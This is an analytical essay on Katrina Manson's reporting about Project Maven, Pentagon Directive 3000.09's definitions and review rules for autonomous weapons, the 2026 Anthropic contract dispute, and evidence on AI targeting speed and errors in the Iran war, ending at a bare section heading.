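# Katrina Manson's reporting on Pentagon autonomy policy and autonomous weapons

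## Manson's reporting and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Katrina Manson covers technology and national security for Bloomberg News. Her book *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare*, published in March 2026, tells the history of the program through which the Pentagon brought AI into targeting. Much of her work bears on how far a military may let a machine choose what to attack. The United States sets out its policy on this in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014. Manson has reported on the policy, the international talks, and the officials who want weapons to act faster than people can think.

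Manson came to the subject in 2017, the year Project Maven began, as US foreign policy and defense correspondent for the *Financial Times*, and later moved to Bloomberg. Manson had previously spent a dozen years reporting from African countries, and describes that work in a book excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, as training in the distance between policy and reality. Around 2023, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Manson an unclassified demonstration of Maven Smart System, the program's main product. Manson drew on the visit for a Bloomberg feature, "AI Warfare Is Already Here". After it ran, people told Manson that the full story required talking to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who had been Maven's first chief.

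Maven Smart System is software that Palantir, a data analytics company, built to Cukor's idea of a "Google Earth for war". It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and approved public sources on one digital map. GZERO Media (2026) reported from an interview with Manson that more than 179 data feeds ran into it by spring 2026. Computer vision, the branch of AI that recognizes objects in images, marks possible targets. An operator can click on a mark, take its coordinates and match it with a weapon. The military has since added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson explained to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that these models don't find targets in the images but speed up the steps around the decision to strike. Every US combatant command now has the system.

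People had argued for years about whether AI in war was hype, a black box, or a danger to civilians, but "without concrete examples", as Manson told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). Manson's stated aim for the book was to supply some, showing what an algorithm did on a given battlefield and whether it worked by the military's own standards.

### The sources and their limits

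Maven is hard to check from outside. Its budget is classified. It has also been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests since shortly after 2018, when Google employees protested their company's part in it, according to Jakub Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book for Lawfare. Reporters therefore depend on people and the documents they are willing to share. Manson conducted more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, according to the publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *Project Maven* (2026). She also reviewed documents, including a draft paper that Cukor wrote in 2017. Many of her sources are identified only as "one person" or "one Mavenite". Readers can't weigh the interests of unnamed sources, so a claim that rests on one of them deserves less confidence than a claim supported by several named people or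 a document.

Cukor speaks under his own name, and the book depends on him more than on anyone else. He took most of a year to agree to a first meeting, in mid-2024, and barely let Manson take notes at it. They then talked every Friday for a year. These conversations provided detail that no records request would have, but they also gave Cukor, the book's central figure, many chances to explain himself.

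The dispute over Palantir is an example of how Manson handles the problem. Some people accused Cukor of favoring the company for Maven's contracts. Manson established that he spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights. Cukor strongly disputes the accusation, and Manson understands that nobody ever upheld it. She concludes that Cukor always expected Palantir to win. When discussing whether he influenced the competition in its favor, she told Hendrix only that this is harder to analyze after the fact.

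Kraus notes that leaders of military projects generally try to control what outsiders learn, so readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. He still finds her tone consistently neutral and her storytelling even-handed, with conflicting perspectives often set out so that readers can decide. That is reassuring about the writing but less so about the access, since even a scrupulous reporter can only balance the accounts that people are willing to give.

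Some of the contents are evidence against heavy curation. When the Maven team first sent algorithms to Somalia in 2017, the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, who disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. People intent on selling the program would be unlikely to emphasize that error rate. But these failures are old, and the program's backers can comfortably present them as early setbacks before a success. In March, Manson was still putting questions to officials about the 2026 war against Iran, where the US military has used Maven at a far larger scale, and could not say how much they would answer.

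### Who selects the target

Whether any of Manson's examples involves an autonomous weapon depends on a definition, and the one that binds the US military is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current title of Directive 3000.09. (What follows uses the text of January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.)

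Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This definition does not require modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably meets it.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects targets and fires by itself, but its design lets a person intervene and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual examples are the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, defensive systems that the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s and that can detect and shoot at incoming threats faster than any human. By the directive's wording, an operator-supervised system is a kind of autonomous weapon, although commentators tend to present it as a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

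A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The operator must make that selection, but the system can search for and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target. Even a missile that locks on after launch qualifies, as long as the crew's procedures maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the chosen targets.

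Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human "in the loop" approves each engagement, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second most closely to operator-supervised ones. The first match is inexact because an operator can select a formation of ten tanks once and send a semi-autonomous weapon system against all ten, making one decision for ten engagements. Neither phrase covers an autonomous weapon that nobody is supervising.

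Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, and Lauren Kahn, a former adviser in the same field, think it is a mistake to look for a yes or no answer on whether a weapon is autonomous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), they describe autonomy as a spectrum, the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is. This seems right as a description of the weapons. But the rules still have to separate autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, because most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, and semi-autonomous ones don't.

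### Autonomy at rest and autonomy on the move

Maven Smart System, the program at the center of Manson's reporting, fits none of these classes, at least on Horowitz and Kahn's account. They separate the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Software that recommends targets belongs to the targeting process, and in their view it is not a weapon system. If they are right, the directive does not govern Maven, because it covers only weapon systems. General Chris Donahue commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, and Kraus relates that in Manson's book he agrees wholeheartedly that Maven is a weapons system. Donahue was presumably describing what the software does for an army at war, not interpreting the directive. Still, which rules apply to Maven depends on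 whether it is a weapon system.

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who approved Project Maven in April 2017, told Manson that AI was always about the pursuit of autonomy. He divided autonomy into two kinds, a distinction that doesn't depend on the word "weapon". Autonomy at rest is software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons. Manson told Hendrix that Maven Smart System has essentially become this; people still take part at several stages, but the process could in principle become automatic. Autonomy on the move means machines that act at the front, crossing the lines ahead of the troops. Some of Maven's backers imagined drones in the air, on the water and underwater, using common software to share information and pursue targets.

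Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes that targeting was the intention all along and considers the evidence strong. Work's testimony supports her conclusion, but he was explaining his aims years later, when it was clear what the software had become.

Work's distinction exposes a gap in the directive. The three classes sort autonomy on the move according to who selected the target, and they take almost no account of how that choice was prepared. Suppose Maven's software finds a vehicle, identifies it as hostile and proposes a missile, and an operator accepts. The missile is semi-autonomous because it flies to a target that an operator selected, whether the operator studied the images for an hour or accepted the proposal in two seconds. The classes don't settle whether a two-second acceptance is enough human judgment.

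### When the formation scatters

Target selection can also become unclear after launch. In an example Tan gives in Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a drone swarm to strike it. At this point the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense allows an operator to select a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group of potential targets, and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example.

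By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. The swarm no longer has a formation to hit, so it can either search for the tanks one by one or stop.

One can argue that nothing important has changed, because the commander chose those vehicles and they are the same vehicles wherever they have driven. Finding them again means tracking and identifying targets, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

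The argument would hold if the swarm's software could recognize each tank as a member of the original group. More probably, it can only recognize a model of tank. It would then attack any tanks of that model it found in the search area, including any that had arrived in the meantime. Under the glossary, a specific type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", is not a specific target group. On this reading, the drones are now selecting targets, and the weapon the brigade launched as semi-autonomous is autonomous. Tan notes that confining the search to a fixed area does not obviously preserve the original selection.

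The directive also requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended to break off or get further input from an operator. A cautious designer would have the swarm report that the formation has gone and wait. That works if the radio link works and somebody decided beforehand whether "this formation" included its tanks after they scattered. If nobody decided that, the drones have no stated intention to compare their situation with. Tan adds that if the swarm's strike then broke the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

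The classification also depends heavily on the word "intended". The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to what the weapon is intended to engage, whereas an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets for itself. A swarm that chased stray tanks because of a software fault could still count as a malfunctioning semi-autonomous weapon. It would be much harder to classify that way if its designers had planned for scattered formations, though its behavior would look identical from the ground.

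For the same reason, a weapon's abilities don't settle its class. A weapon that can complete the whole targeting cycle alone may still be used under rules that forbid it from doing so. Tan's example is the Altius, a family of drones from the defense company Anduril that can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator must decide whether to attack. That puts the operator in the loop and makes the weapon, as used, semi-autonomous. However, if the developers intend the weapon to have an autonomous mode as well, the directive requires the approvals for an autonomous weapon, even if crews seldom use that mode.

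Manson reports that at least two secret American weapons, one for the air and one for the water, have AI targeting systems and could watch for targets, choose them and kill them "entirely on their own". This describes what the weapons can do. The orders under which a commander would launch them are a separate matter, and harder for a reporter to find out.

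## What Pentagon policy requires of human judgment

If the two secret weapons Manson describes passed the Pentagon's reviews, Directive 3000.09 would let a commander launch them without anyone approving each strike. The directive, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It sets a standard for weapon design and a procedure for checking that weapons meet it.

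Pentagon policy requires that the people who command and operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The policy never defines "appropriate". Tan, in Just Security, cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with a weapon's operating environment. A separate clause requires the people who authorize or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

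### From prototype to battlefield

Every weapon that the directive covers must be tested, including semi-autonomous ones. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things a weapon does that nobody planned. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This criticism is fair insofar as the directive sets no acceptable error rate and leaves officials to work out minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

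Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review is mostly about plans. The officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second review, they need evidence, including a demonstration that the controls and training let crews exercise the judgment the design was meant to allow.

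Formal development starts fairly late in a weapon's life. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not restrict the research, prototyping and early experiments that come before it. A military service can therefore build a prototype that finds and attacks targets by itself before any senior reviewer has to approve it.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still have to meet the human-judgment standard and pass the tests:

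- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon selects "materiel targets", such as missiles or drones. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force always needs the review.

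The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, among other things. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters in 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also does not bind other agencies. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that this leaves out the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad. Manson's reporting adds a concrete example of the agency's involvement, as she told Bateman that the CIA helped get an early version of one of the secret weapons, an aerial drone, to the region around Ukraine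 for trials.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review requirements. The waiver doesn't cover the human-judgment standard or the testing rules, so an urgent weapon would still have to meet both, but senior officials would no longer have to check that it did.

It is unclear how much the Pentagon has used this procedure. Tan knows of no report that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

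### A clarification with some changes in it

Pentagon directives come up for review every ten years, and Horowitz's office rewrote this one in time for January 2023. By his account, people had misread the original. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and much of the new material is explanatory. A full-page flowchart lists the questions that determine whether a weapon needs senior review. A new working group advises program managers on whether review is needed and collects the information the reviewers need. The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most specific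 of these for a weapon, because it means people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Horowitz told reporters that the new version of the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A second official, who was unnamed, called it "a clarification, not a major change" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

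This is mostly right, but the policy has some substantive changes from the Department of Defense's 2012 text. One change makes it stricter by requiring a weapon to keep its attack within an intended area as well as an intended time. Others loosen it, including a new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which could cover a lot of weapons if the military buys drones in large numbers.

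The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text replaces that rule with a test of whether the weapon has any mode in which its makers intend it to function autonomously. In most cases the two should give the same result, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode. But the newer test depends on what the makers intend, rather than requiring them to prevent the weapon from selecting new targets after losing contact.

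The 2023 waiver also no longer expressly excludes the legal review, which under the 2012 policy had to go ahead however urgent the need. This change probably matters less than it seems to, because another paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the military services to review the legality of every weapon they acquire.

### The promise of a human in the loop

Manson's main argument about the policy is that officials misdescribe it. US military leaders say there will always be a human in the loop, but she told Hendrix, "That isn't US Defense Department policy." The policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, which she thinks is very different and implies supervision.

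Manson's first point is correct, and its strongest support comes from Horowitz, who likes the policy. He writes that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that his office left those words out on purpose. He gives two reasons why leaders promise one anyway. Senior people sometimes misstate policy, and "the loop" can mean different things. Someone always authorizes a military operation and sends forces into it, so in that sense there is always a human in the loop, but this doesn't mean that a person approves each target.

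In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It makes no comparable promise for conventional weapons.

Manson's second point, that "appropriate" implies supervision, is an interpretation and may be too generous to the directive. Supervision suggests that somebody is watching and could step in. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then looks for a target and steers toward whatever it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts this as human judgment at two levels, because an accountable person authorized the attack and another fired the weapon. On his reading, decisions made before the weapon has found a target can satisfy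 the directive.

Horowitz defends that result by comparing the missile with existing weapons. A fighter crew can't take back a radar-guided missile either, and in his view the new missile differs only in having a smarter seeker. The comparison works for the lack of a recall button, but less well for the choice of target. A crew firing a conventional guided missile has chosen what it should hit, whereas a crew firing Horowitz's missile has chosen only where to send it and what kind of target it should look for. The disagreement is over whether that is enough human judgment, and calling the seeker smarter doesn't settle it.

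Horowitz's better argument is that no single rule would suit every weapon. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System has an automatic mode for when more missiles are arriving than a person can track, and requiring an operator to approve each shot would defeat its purpose. An autonomous tank would meet far more kinds of target in much messier surroundings, so Horowitz expects it to need much more oversight. A standard that varies with the circumstances can cover both weapons.

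The drawback of this wording is that outsiders can't tell what would violate it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that it recognizes the value of human judgment, but criticized the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up an ambiguity that dated from 2012. Horowitz's own defense of the directive partly supports this criticism, because he describes its requirements as a collection of those that all weapons must already meet, such as working as intended and complying with the law. If so, it is hard to think of a weapon that would meet every other requirement but fail for lack of appropriate human judgment.

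Manson and Horowitz agree on what the text says, and both dislike the slogan. Horowitz worries that it discourages the military from building weapons it is allowed to build. Manson's reporting raises the concern that the public will mistake the slogan for a written guarantee.

### Six points in a targeting cycle

Manson's evidence from practice comes from Maven Smart System. In 2023 and 2024 she spent time with people developing it, who counted six points in their decision-making cycle at which a human took part. With Maven's help, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Her wording doesn't make clear whether the supervisor's role is at one of the three points or at a fourth, so either two or three points were unchanged.

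The count is one group's view of its own work and can't represent all American targeting. It is also at least two years old, and Maven has grown a good deal since then. Still, the people who supplied the count were building the system and had no obvious motive to exaggerate how many humans it displaced.

What the remaining people do matters as much as how many of them there are. An officer in Manson's Bloomberg feature described approving the software's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The military says people still make the final decision, and Manson reports this as true. The commander decides whether to strike and bears the responsibility.

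Manson told Bateman that promising a human will always decide is not enough to show how AI changes the work, because shorter cycles leave less time to doubt the machine. She would want the military to disclose how long people take over each decision and how many sources they use to check each target. Those figures would show better than any definition whether people use judgment when they select "accept" or do it by reflex. Some of the people she interviewed argued that Maven could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and investigators could trace a decision back through the records. Both views could be right, since good records of hurried decisions would help after a mistake, but only if the military let somebody look at them.

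None of this breaches the directive, which since 2023 has expressly excluded systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this boundary is out of date and that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system. The human-judgment standard would then apply to Maven, and the six points would bear on whether Maven complies with the directive.

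### Anthropic and the word "appropriate"

In early 2026 the wording became the subject of a contract dispute. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy on January 9 requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had moved early into classified work, and its Claude models were part of Maven Smart System. It refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

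Anthropic did not object to military autonomy in general and had bid in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons and needed more testing. According to Manson's summary, the Pentagon maintained that it does not conduct mass domestic surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons.

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons once they pass review. Anthropic wanted its models kept out of such weapons, so the reply doesn't answer its objection. The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon could rewrite it after a company had relied on it.

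Manson told Bateman that the two sides seemed close to an agreement and that the talks came down "to some extent" to the word "appropriate". She suggested that a company uncomfortable with so loose a term would have reason to ask what it was contributing to. Her account fits the directive's text well, since a contract that borrowed its phrase would presumably have permitted Horowitz's missile. But she hedged the account and did not say in the interview who had told her. She also saw a political fight, in which President Trump called the company left-wing nut jobs, and she found it hard to separate from the dispute over principle. The dispute went to court and was still unresolved when she spoke to Hendrix in April.

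Google reportedly accepted broader terms in April, when it signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", with some restrictive language. An article from Fudan University attributes this to a Reuters report, which was based on reporting by The Information.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, published by the White House as NSPM-11, that tells the defense secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It also addresses the Anthropic problem by requiring the use of contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision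 of Biden-era guardrails on military AI.

At least for autonomous weapons, the extent of the change depends on a text that nobody outside the government seems to have seen. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it gives no instruction to keep or drop the human-judgment standard. The deadline was September 3, and no new version appears to have been released by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without making it public.

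Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of hastily rewriting the directive, especially if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He framed the issue in terms of military self-interest. The six questions that Senator Gallego's office (2026) published include how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights abroad.

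Congress has considered putting parts of the directive into law. One draft provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would add notification requirements for waivers to the US Code. The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10. The draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would assign the job of checking that weapons perform to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

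The Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, unlike the directive, explains much of what it means. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Manson thinks the directive's current wording requires similar supervision. A missile that nobody can overrule after launch would probably not meet the draft's requirements. Liang was uncertain whether the draft would get through the full Congress. The House committee's version, approved on June 5, covers many of the same issues in less detail and defers more to the Pentagon.

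## Why officials want speed and autonomy, and what the tests show

Officials who want more autonomy in war mostly defend it on practical grounds. They argue that it is faster, it keeps working when an enemy jams the radios, China will build it anyway, and machines make fewer mistakes than people. The public evidence is fairly good for speed but poor for fewer mistakes.

### Faster than the enemy can react

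Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East. In March 2026 he said AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Manson reports that Cooper also credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds.

The war against Iran is the main evidence. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven mapped the enemy, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and generated options for the attack.

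Manson's reporting establishes that the military used Maven and Claude in the campaign, but she told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners can prepare a target list long before a war starts. Speed should help most with what the military calls dynamic targets, which are moving or that nobody had chosen in advance.

According to GZERO Media, she also reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure capacity, not strikes. The campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day, so Maven's capacity probably didn't limit the campaign unless operators rejected most of what it processed. By July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper was telling the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

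Speed leaves less time to check targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow.

Manson cites Jim Mattis, defense secretary in Trump's first term, for a different objection, that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. She pointed out in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran despite everything it had hit. This was still true in late November, when O'Connor reported that Iran was attacking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade.

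This counts against the larger claim, which Manson hears from many of AI's advocates, that AI will help deter or win wars, but it doesn't refute Cooper's claim about faster decisions. Manson has spent years thinking about Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued in 1899 that mass-produced weapons would make wars longer and less decisive. Cukor might agree with some of this. He told her that AI's value lay partly in the questions and preparation before a war, and she thinks he saw how it could help judge things like an enemy's will to fight.

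### Jamming and China's numbers

Speed is mainly an argument for software at headquarters, while the case for weapons that pick their own targets depends more on jamming. Manson told Bateman that Ukraine and Russia would probably each produce four million drones this year. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, so some drones in Ukraine now trail a fiber-optic cable. Manson doubts that a cable from a ship would be enough in a war over Taiwan, and American planners want drones that can find and attack a target without a link to a pilot.

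Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, calls his version of this "hellscape". In Manson's account of his public remarks, large numbers of autonomous and other platforms would hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for about a month, giving more US forces time to arrive and diplomats time to work. The plan is also a response to China having many more ships than the United States and far more capacity to build them. Cheap drones are one thing the US might be able to produce in bulk.

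The Biden administration started a program called Replicator for this purpose in August 2023. Its goal was thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026, according to Bajak (2023) in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

Manson learned that officials tried to put Maven's algorithms on such drones. They collected a huge amount of imagery of Chinese vessels and trained the algorithms on it. In the summer of 2025 they showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, video of the software recognizing Chinese destroyers. The software could do this some of the time.

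Installing the software on the drones went badly. The algorithms arrived late and had to work on several companies' machines. Some of those companies said their own computer vision was good enough, though Manson understands that it was trained on much less data. Ocean spray could also land on the lens of a small surface drone and make the algorithm lose the ship it was tracking.

The argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary is partly sound, since a drone that selects its own target doesn't need a radio link to do so. But the drone then depends on its camera, which hasn't yet proved reliable at sea. Any human judgment would also have to come before launch, as with Horowitz's air-to-air missile.

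### Who is forcing whom

Donahue, the general who used Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson after returning from Europe, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." Kraus thinks competition is perhaps the strongest reason for the United States to automate war, and that the fear behind it is partly genuine. He cites a British defense official whose American counterparts whispered in private briefings that they were not ready for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

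Manson questions who started the race. She told Bateman that the fear of Chinese military AI was "invented a little bit" to encourage and permit the American effort. Her reason was that US documents discuss the technology before Chinese military documents do. Bateman, who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when Maven began, said he had often seen fear of an adversary drive work on a weapon that the United States then fielded first.

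The dates of documents are weak evidence about who is ahead, because a military can build things it hasn't written about. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, he replied only that it is very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind. But the dates weaken Donahue's claim that the adversary makes the choice. If the United States is ahead, China has to respond partly to American choices, and a Chinese general could make the same claim about the United States.

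### Fewer mistakes

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it. One member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if the project's work on drone video "had not been delayed", and he blamed the delay on Google's resistance. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" and that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

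Nobody can test what an algorithm would have done in 2011 or in Kabul, but people can test the general claim that machines can't be worse than people. Early results, such as Maven's error rate in Somalia, contradict it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and at under 30 percent in bad conditions. The algorithms have presumably improved since then. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the military uses people and software together, and software that is less accurate than an analyst overall can still catch something the analyst missed.

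The school strike in Iran is harder to interpret. On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside its compound until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

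Most early reports suggested that AI was not to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models were at fault and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A week later, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from outdated information. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems didn't share data.

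Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on November 26. By then, media reports were citing over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

AI's role is therefore unconfirmed. The best-supported cause is an old record that nobody corrected, though the software may still have contributed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed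 up such errors.

Minab shows a weakness in the Maven team's argument, which is mostly about seeing better. Better object recognition might have helped in Kabul, where the military misidentified people. In Minab, somebody needed to check whether the file's description of a building was still correct. Software could help with that too, for instance by comparing new and old satellite images. But Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

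### Who bears the responsibility

Manson and one of her reviewers, Holly Cullen, disagree about where to place the blame for such deaths. According to Cullen's *Rules of engagement* (2026), Manson argues that pointing to policy choices about acceptable targets and casualties shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use the AI. Cullen thinks policy shouldn't be separated from design and use, because designers and users make policy choices when they decide on a system's settings.

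Cullen seems right that setting a system to tolerate a high risk of civilian deaths is a policy, whoever sets it. Her example is weaker. She suggests that AI targeting in the school strike may have worked as intended, with the United States accepting a high risk to civilians to hit an important military target. But according to most of the reporting, the military thought the school itself was part of a naval base. Cullen does acknowledge reports that the databases were out of date.

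She is more worried about individuals than about states, because a state is responsible for its attacks whether a soldier or a machine picked the target. Following orders is no defense to a war crime, so following an AI's recommendation shouldn't be one either. But a soldier may lack the information or the authority to challenge the recommendation. Responsibility might then move up the chain of command, and Cullen leaves open where it would stop.

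Pollard, a former intelligence officer, reviewed Manson's book in *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*. He accepts that Maven saves American lives, but he considers this a moral hazard because the prospect of American deaths makes political leaders hesitate before going to war. His objection would apply even if the machines worked well.

### Goalkeeper, Whiplash and the towboat

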